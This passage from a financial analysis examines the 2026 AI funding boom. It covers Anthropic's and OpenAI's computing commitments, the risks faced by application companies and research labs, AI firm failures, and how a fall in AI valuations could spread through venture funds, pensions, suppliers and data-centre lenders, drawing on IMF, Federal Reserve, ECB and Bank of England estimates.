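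Anthropic looks able to meet its commitments for now. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before its listing raised more than $110 billion. If annualised revenue grows about 40% a year from $80 billion, the payments due before 2031 will take 58% of revenue, the same share that computing took in the third quarter. To justify the listing price, revenue would have to grow faster, by about 55% a year with the inputs used earlier. Shareholders could therefore lose a lot of money even if Anthropic pays its bills. If revenue grows at 55%, though, the company will need more computing than it has signed for.

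OpenAI has less financial leeway. A source told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is available cash, it would last 35 months at this year's expected burn of $45 billion. Annualised revenue is about $12.5 billion below plan. If costs stay as planned, that shortfall would raise the burn to $57.5 billion a year, and the cash would last 27 months.

OpenAI's longer-term plans are much larger. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put its data centre commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Some of those deals were not binding, so the figure is an upper estimate of what it owed at the time. OpenAI also buys more of its own chips and servers than Anthropic does, so it spends more up front. In 2025 it paid about 81% of its cost of revenue to Microsoft, another supplier that is also a shareholder, according to Cape Fear Advisors'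 *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

### Companies that build on other firms' models

Many AI companies buy access to a leading model instead of developing one, and build a product around it, such as a coding tool or a service that reviews contracts. They have few computing commitments, and falling model prices help them. If a customer pays $100 a month and the model costs $60, the company keeps $40. If the model's price halves, the company keeps $70, at least until competitors cut their own prices.

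A company that charges a fixed subscription can lose money on heavy users. Suppose ten customers each pay $20 a month, and nine of them use $8 of computing each while the tenth uses $200. The company collects $200 and spends $272. Cursor's maker moved its $20 plan towards usage-based limits in June 2025, then apologised and offered refunds after customers received unexpected charges. Charging for usage protects the margin, but it also encourages customers to use less.

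The supplier can also become a competitor. Spellbook, which reviews contracts, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report cited by Sacra. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI would buy the coding tool Windsurf, Anthropic sharply reduced Windsurf's direct access to its models. An application company with fast-growing revenue may depend on a supplier that can raise its costs, copy its product or cut off its access.

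A new competitor can quickly hurt an AI company's valuation. Investors valued the writing tool Jasper at $1.5 billion in October 2022, about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could do much of the same work for free. Jasper reportedly cut the internal valuation of its common shares by 20% the following year.

Application companies can defend themselves by switching between suppliers, as Spellbook did, or by training their own model on top of an open-weight one. Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which gives it more control over its costs. The most useful figures for an investor are therefore the gross margin after model costs and how many customers stay when the supplier offers a similar product, neither of which can be inferred from revenue growth alone.

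### Laboratories with little revenue

Some AI laboratories are valued at billions of dollars before they have much to sell. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 to build a safe superintelligent system before any other product. Investors valued it at $5 billion that September and at $32 billion in April 2025. It raised another $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation in July 2025, before it had released a product.

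A revenue multiple is meaningless for such companies, but investors can still calculate the chance of success needed to justify their prices. With the required return, time and dilution used earlier, a $32 billion valuation requires an exit worth $122 billion on average. If the company would be worth $1.2 trillion if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, the chance of success must be about 10% to justify that valuation. If investors come to believe that the chance is 5%, the price halves.

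No sales report can trigger that change, so the valuation can stay high for a long time. It depends instead on news about research results, rivals' progress and staff. Thinking Machines lost co-founder Andrew Tulloch to Meta in October 2025 and two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, to OpenAI in January 2026. A company whose value lies mostly in its researchers can lose much of that value in a week, even if it keeps all its customers.

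These laboratories are safer than the large model developers in that their latest investors could recover most of their money even if the headline valuation fell by 80%. Those investors usually have a liquidation preference, and a laboratory that spends slowly and signs few long contracts still has much of the money it raised.

### AI companies that have already lost most of their value

Inflection AI is a clear example of a laboratory that lost most of its staff. In June 2023, it raised $1.3 billion at a valuation of about $4 billion to build a friendly chatbot called Pi, which attracted few paying customers. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of its employees. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license Inflection's models. That was roughly 84% less than the headline valuation.

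Investors still reportedly got back 1.1 to 1.5 times what they had put in. They had invested about $1.5 billion in total, so Microsoft's payment can't have covered those returns alone. The rest must have come from unspent money or the value of the shares they kept.

Stability AI's main problem was its computing bill. The company helped to create Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator that anyone could download for free, and investors valued the company at $1 billion in October 2022. In 2023 it was reportedly on course to spend about $99 million on computing, against revenue of $11 million. New investors rescued it in June 2024 with about $80 million. In the deal, suppliers reportedly forgave around $100 million of debt and released it from $300 million of future payments. The company didn't publish a new valuation, but without those concessions its shares might have been worth nothing.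 The suppliers could afford to forgive that debt, which was far smaller than what the largest laboratories now owe.

Builder.ai failed because much of its reported revenue didn't exist. The London company, which offered to build apps with the help of AI, had raised more than $450 million from investors including Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, at a valuation of over $1 billion. In 2025, new management cut its estimate of 2024 revenue from $220 million to about $55 million. If the company had been valued at a fixed multiple of revenue, that correction alone would have cut its valuation by three-quarters. A lender then seized $37 million from its accounts, and in May the company said it would enter insolvency proceedings.

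Humane made a small AI device that people wore on their clothes, and investors valued the company at about $850 million in 2023. The device sold poorly. Reviewers found it slow and unreliable, and for a time customers returned more devices than they bought. In February 2025, HP agreed to buy most of the company's assets for $116 million, 86% below the 2023 valuation.

Unlike Airtable, none of these companies had a large business that grew quickly and then slowed. They failed while demand for AI was rising fast, so their losses are poor evidence of what would happen to stronger companies if that demand weakened. The setbacks at OpenAI and Canva in 2026 are closer to that case, and neither company has lost most of its value.

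## How a fall in AI valuations would spread to funding

If a company as large as OpenAI lost most of its value, the loss would also affect people who have never bought its shares. The harm would depend largely on what those affected owe. An endowment with no debts can wait years for a paper loss to reverse. A hedge fund that borrowed to buy the same shares may have to sell within days, as Situational Awareness did in July 2026. A data centre owner whose tenant stops paying may default on its loans.

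### Venture funds and the institutions behind them

A venture fund rarely has to sell in a downturn, because it borrows little and its investors can't withdraw their money. But lower valuations make it harder for its manager to raise the next fund.

Institutions pay for new commitments partly with cash from old ones. Suppose an endowment receives $200 million a year from its older venture funds and has promised to pay the same amount each year into newer ones. If a drop in exits halves that income, it must find $100 million elsewhere, perhaps by selling listed shares that have also fallen in price. It will probably keep its existing promises, since an investor who doesn't pay can lose part of its stake, so it can save money only by promising less to future funds.

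This cash was scarce even before the autumn sell-off, because American venture exits in 2025 were worth less than that year's new investments. Emily Zheng of PitchBook told Garfinkle in November 2026 that "the IPO window has not reopened" except for a few companies such as SpaceX and Anthropic.

Dina explains that many companies now stay private for longer than a venture fund lasts. Continuation funds like Lightspeed's partly address this by having an outside buyer pay the original investors without an exit. In a downturn, though, the buyer will want a discount, and a manager who accepts one may have to mark down holdings in its other funds.

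When funds are slow to update their marks, the squeeze can start early. Suppose an endowment aims to keep 20% of its money in venture funds and listed shares fall by 25%. The table assumes that marks respond as they did in the mutual fund study, by 0.28% for each 1% market move in the same quarter and by 1.25% after two more quarters.

| | Listed shares | Venture funds, as marked | Venture's share of the total |
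|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | $8 billion | $2 billion | 20% |
| Same quarter | $6 billion | $1.86 billion | 24% |
| Two quarters later | $6 billion | $1.38 billion | 19% |

In the first quarter, the endowment holds almost $300 million more in venture funds than its target, so it stops making commitments. Two quarters later, it is below its target and could resume them. If managers had marked down their holdings immediately, the endowment would have had no reason to stop.

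The shortage can also reach companies that have nothing to do with AI. In *Propagation of Financial Shocks* (2015), Richard Townsend studied companies outside information technology after the internet crash. Their chances of raising more money fell further if their venture investors also held stakes in internet companies. A medical start-up could similarly lose its funding because its main investor had bet heavily on AI.

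Hedge funds and corporations, which supply much of today's late-stage money, could cut off funding sooner because they have made no ten-year commitment and can skip the next round.

### What savers would lose

Most savers have far more money invested in listed AI companies than in private ones. AI stocks made up roughly 44% of the value of the S&P 500 in 2025, according to the Bank of England's *All chips in!* Suppose a saver has a $100,000 pension, with half in an S&P 500 fund and 1% in venture funds. If AI stocks fell by 40%, the saver would lose $8,800 on the index fund. If the venture funds lost half their value, the saver would lose another $500.

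Losses on AI investments are only on paper for someone who retires in 20 years, but a pension fund can need cash much sooner. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF) blog post *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) warn that pension funds and insurers now hold more derivatives and more assets that are hard to sell. A derivative is a contract that can require the losing side to pay cash at short notice. A fund that needs cash but can't sell its private stakes will sell government bonds or listed shares instead, which pushes down the prices of assets unrelated to AI. Many of these institutions also use the same asset managers, so they may all sell at once.

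Funds for individual investors can prevent a run by capping withdrawals. If a fund pays out at most 5% of its assets each quarter and investors ask for 15%, each gets a third of what they requested. In 2026, Blue Owl, Ares, Apollo, Blackstone and KKR limited withdrawals from private credit funds, which lend directly to companies, according to The New Arab's *IMF warns Middle East war driving financial stability risks*. The caps keep the funds from having to sell loans cheaply, but investors have to wait for their money, and the funds have less to lend.

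### Companies that own or supply AI laboratories

Large technology companies have reported profits from the rise in AI valuations. Alphabet's and Amazon's "other income" includes gains from revaluing their stakes in Anthropic, according to *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Suppose a company earns $100 billion from its own business and its stake in a laboratory rises in value from $60 billion to $90 billion. It reports a pre-tax profit of $130 billion. If the stake halves in value the next year and the business earns the same amount, its reported profit falls 58% to $55 billion. The company has lost no cash and can still pay its bills. Its shareholders may lose more if they had expected the $30 billion gain to recur every year.

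A supplier that invests in its own customer is more exposed. Suppose a chip maker owns $10 billion of a laboratory's shares, has lent it $5 billion and expects $12 billion of profit from the laboratory's orders. If the laboratory can't raise more money, the shares might lose 80% of their value and the loan 40%, and half the orders might never arrive. The chip maker would lose $10 billion on its investments and $6 billion of expected profit at the same time.

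The IMF calls this "wrong-way risk". It reviewed 14 circular deals made since 2023. In these deals, investors led by the largest data centre operators put about $300 billion of equity into financially weaker AI firms, alongside $650 billion of debt. In return, the investors secured $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments (Stan, 2026, *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*). The weaker firms owe about $320 billion of the debt themselves.

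If their shares lost half their value and the $320 billion of debt lost 40%, investors and lenders would lose about $280 billion. Companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week of November 2026, so the financial system can absorb a $280 billion loss if it falls on shareholders without debts. The same loss could do much more damage to lenders who had borrowed the money they lent.

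### Lenders to data centres

Companies issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing in 2026 up to October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to Federal Reserve figures cited in *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026). Much of the construction depends on long contracts in which a technology company agrees to rent a data centre from its owner, who borrows against the promised rent.

Suppose an owner builds a data centre for $10 billion, borrowing $8 billion of that at 7% over ten years. Its tenant pays $1.5 billion a year in rent. After $200 million of running costs, the owner has $1.3 billion to cover annual loan payments of $1.14 billion. If the tenant negotiates an 11% rent cut, the owner can no longer make those payments in full.

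If the tenant leaves and a new one pays 30% less, the data centre earns $850 million a year after running costs. That supports only about $6 billion of debt on the same terms. The owner loses its $2 billion and the lenders lose a quarter of their money. The lenders would lose more if the chips became obsolete before the loan ended.

The risk to lenders therefore depends on who rents the building. Meta rents its $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana from a joint venture in which Blue Owl held 80%, and the venture's bonds had an A+ rating. Meta can pay its rent from advertising revenue even if AI valuations collapse, but a laboratory may be unable to pay if it relies on new funding rounds.

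Some chip makers also guarantee lenders a minimum resale value for the chips that secure a loan. If demand for AI fell sharply, used chips would become cheap, and the chip maker would have to pay out on its guarantees while its own sales were falling.

### What the official estimates measure

Four institutions published estimates in October and November 2026. The Federal Reserve's figures appear in Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, and in EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). The Bank of England's figures come from Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

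| Institution | What it counted | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| IMF | Equity and debt in 14 circular deals | $950 billion |
| Federal Reserve | Leases not yet started, purchase contracts and guarantees at seven technology companies | over $3 trillion |
| Federal Reserve | Largest American banks' exposure to technology companies, data centre developers, utilities and others involved in AI finance | close to $1 trillion |
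| European Central Bank (ECB) | Off-balance-sheet commitments at eight technology companies | over $4 trillion |
| Bank of England | Debts and off-balance-sheet commitments of the largest data centre operators | over $4 trillion |

These amounts overlap, so adding them would count many contracts several times. They are also not forecasts of losses, because a company that signs a $100 billion lease loses nothing if it fills the data centre with paying customers.

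The ECB's bad scenario begins with disappointing earnings. Under American accounting rules, a company records a lease as a liability only when it starts using the building. As new data centres open, these liabilities would gradually appear on the companies' balance sheets, and their credit ratings would worsen just as their profits fell short. The IMF's scenario starts with weaker AI investment and profits, and circular deals and borrowing then deepen the fall in prices. Neither scenario includes an estimate of the total loss.

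In the adverse scenario of the IMF's bank stress test, banks with 22% of global banking assets would end up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier. Vamvakidis and Wu don't present this as the result of an AI crash, so it mainly shows how much of the banking system could be weak if a crash happened alongside other shocks.

The direct danger to banks looks limited. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) concludes that euro area banks have no material direct exposure to an AI correction, though they could lose money through their links with funds and other non-bank lenders. American banks have much more exposure, nearly $1 trillion, but this includes loans to profitable technology companies and utilities. A 5% loss would be about $50 billion, and these banks' capital is close to a record high.

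The IMF has nevertheless become more concerned. In April 2026, it said the impact of an AI slowdown on financial stability "appears modest currently". By October, it counted an AI correction among the three main risks to markets. By then, the largest data centre operators' share of the world's investment-grade bonds had risen to 10%, from less than 1% in 2024.

The Bank of England thinks the AI boom's demand for capital may be pushing up interest rates worldwide. If AI companies spent and borrowed less, governments, households and other businesses might be able to borrow more cheaply, provided that frightened lenders didn't also cut lending to everyone else.

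### Who would lose funding first

The first companies to lose funding would probably be those that need a lot of money soon, make no profit and depend on investors who have just lost heavily. Specialist cloud companies that rent out AI chips are obvious candidates. The IMF sees them as possible weak links because they have more debt and lower profits than the largest operators. A laboratory with little revenue but enough cash for several years could last longer than a fast-growing company that has to raise money soon.

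Vamvakidis and Wu note that many direct-lending funds have promised credit lines that borrowers can draw on demand. If nervous borrowers all drew on them at once, the funds would have little left for new loans. A company without a credit line might then be unable to borrow, even if it were as good as one that had arranged a credit line a year earlier.

When rivals run out of money, companies with cash or profits could gain by hiring experienced staff and buying whole businesses, as Bending Spoons did with Airtable and Miro. Bernstein, Townsend and Xu found in *Flight to Safety* that during the 2020 downturn, job seekers on a recruitment site for start-ups shifted their applications towards more established companies. Weaker start-ups received fewer and less qualified applicants.

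Cheaper computing would help companies that rent it. The AI company in the earlier example has revenue of $100 million, spends $55 million serving its customers and makes a profit of $5 million. If that $55 million were all computing costs and they fell by 30%, its profit would rise to $21.5 million. It would keep that gain only if its customers kept buying and competitors didn't cut their prices, and both are less likely if computing got cheaper because demand was weak.

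### Do hot markets waste money?

If boom money mostly goes to bad companies, losing it would do little harm beyond the investors' own losses. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) tested whether it does in *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation*. They took American start-ups that received their first venture funding between 1985 and 2004 and followed them to 2010. They measured how hot the market was by counting the start-ups that received a first investment in the same quarter.

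This study found that companies funded in booms fail more often but include more of the biggest successes. Among companies that reached the stock market, those funded in boom quarters were worth more on their first day of trading, held more patents and had more citations from later patents. The citations are especially useful evidence because they depend less on investor sentiment than a listing price does.

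The pattern also appeared among the most experienced venture firms, which suggests that the same investors take bigger risks when money is plentiful. The failures therefore weren't due only to the inexperienced investors who often arrive during booms. The pattern also held when the researchers used buyout funds' fundraising to isolate the effect of extra money, much as Gompers and Lerner had done.

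A boom can therefore produce more value in total and still give investors lower returns. Suppose that in a quiet market 15 of 100 start-ups succeed and are worth $300 million each, or $4.5 billion in total. In a hot market 10 of 100 succeed and are worth $500 million each, or $5 billion in total. If investors in the hot market paid 30% more for the same percentage of each company, they would get less back for each dollar invested.

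These results are for first investments, which are usually small experiments that investors can stop if they go badly. A laboratory raising $10 billion for data centres is no longer running a cheap experiment. The results are a good reason to worry if seed funding for new AI companies dries up, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the largest rounds are well spent.

### Funding during the autumn 2026 sell-off

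The strongest companies could still raise money in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic raised about $119.5 billion from its listing and the sale to its business partners, and it listed in the same week that Nasdaq companies lost more than $4 trillion. OpenAI also raised money that month, at a higher valuation than in March. Fractile, a London company developing chips to run AI models, raised $720 million from investors including Thrive Capital and Founders Fund. Garfinkle's newsletter listed the Fractile round on 12 November, before the worst week, so the investors may have agreed the price in a calmer market.

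The wider financial system also coped. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that spillovers between markets had been limited, although hedge funds cutting their borrowing had amplified some price moves. Share prices had partly recovered by the time the report appeared on 26 November.

Companies announce completed rounds but not failed ones, so the best-known deals make raising money look easier than it was. Even OpenAI raised far less than it had sought. Zheng expected that if Anthropic's shares performed well, they would return cash to investors and so encourage other deals and exits. The shares were well above their listing price in early December, but lock-ups still prevented most earlier investors from selling.

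A funding decline can also take much longer than two months to show. The Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, but American venture investment still set a record that year, then collapsed over the next three years.
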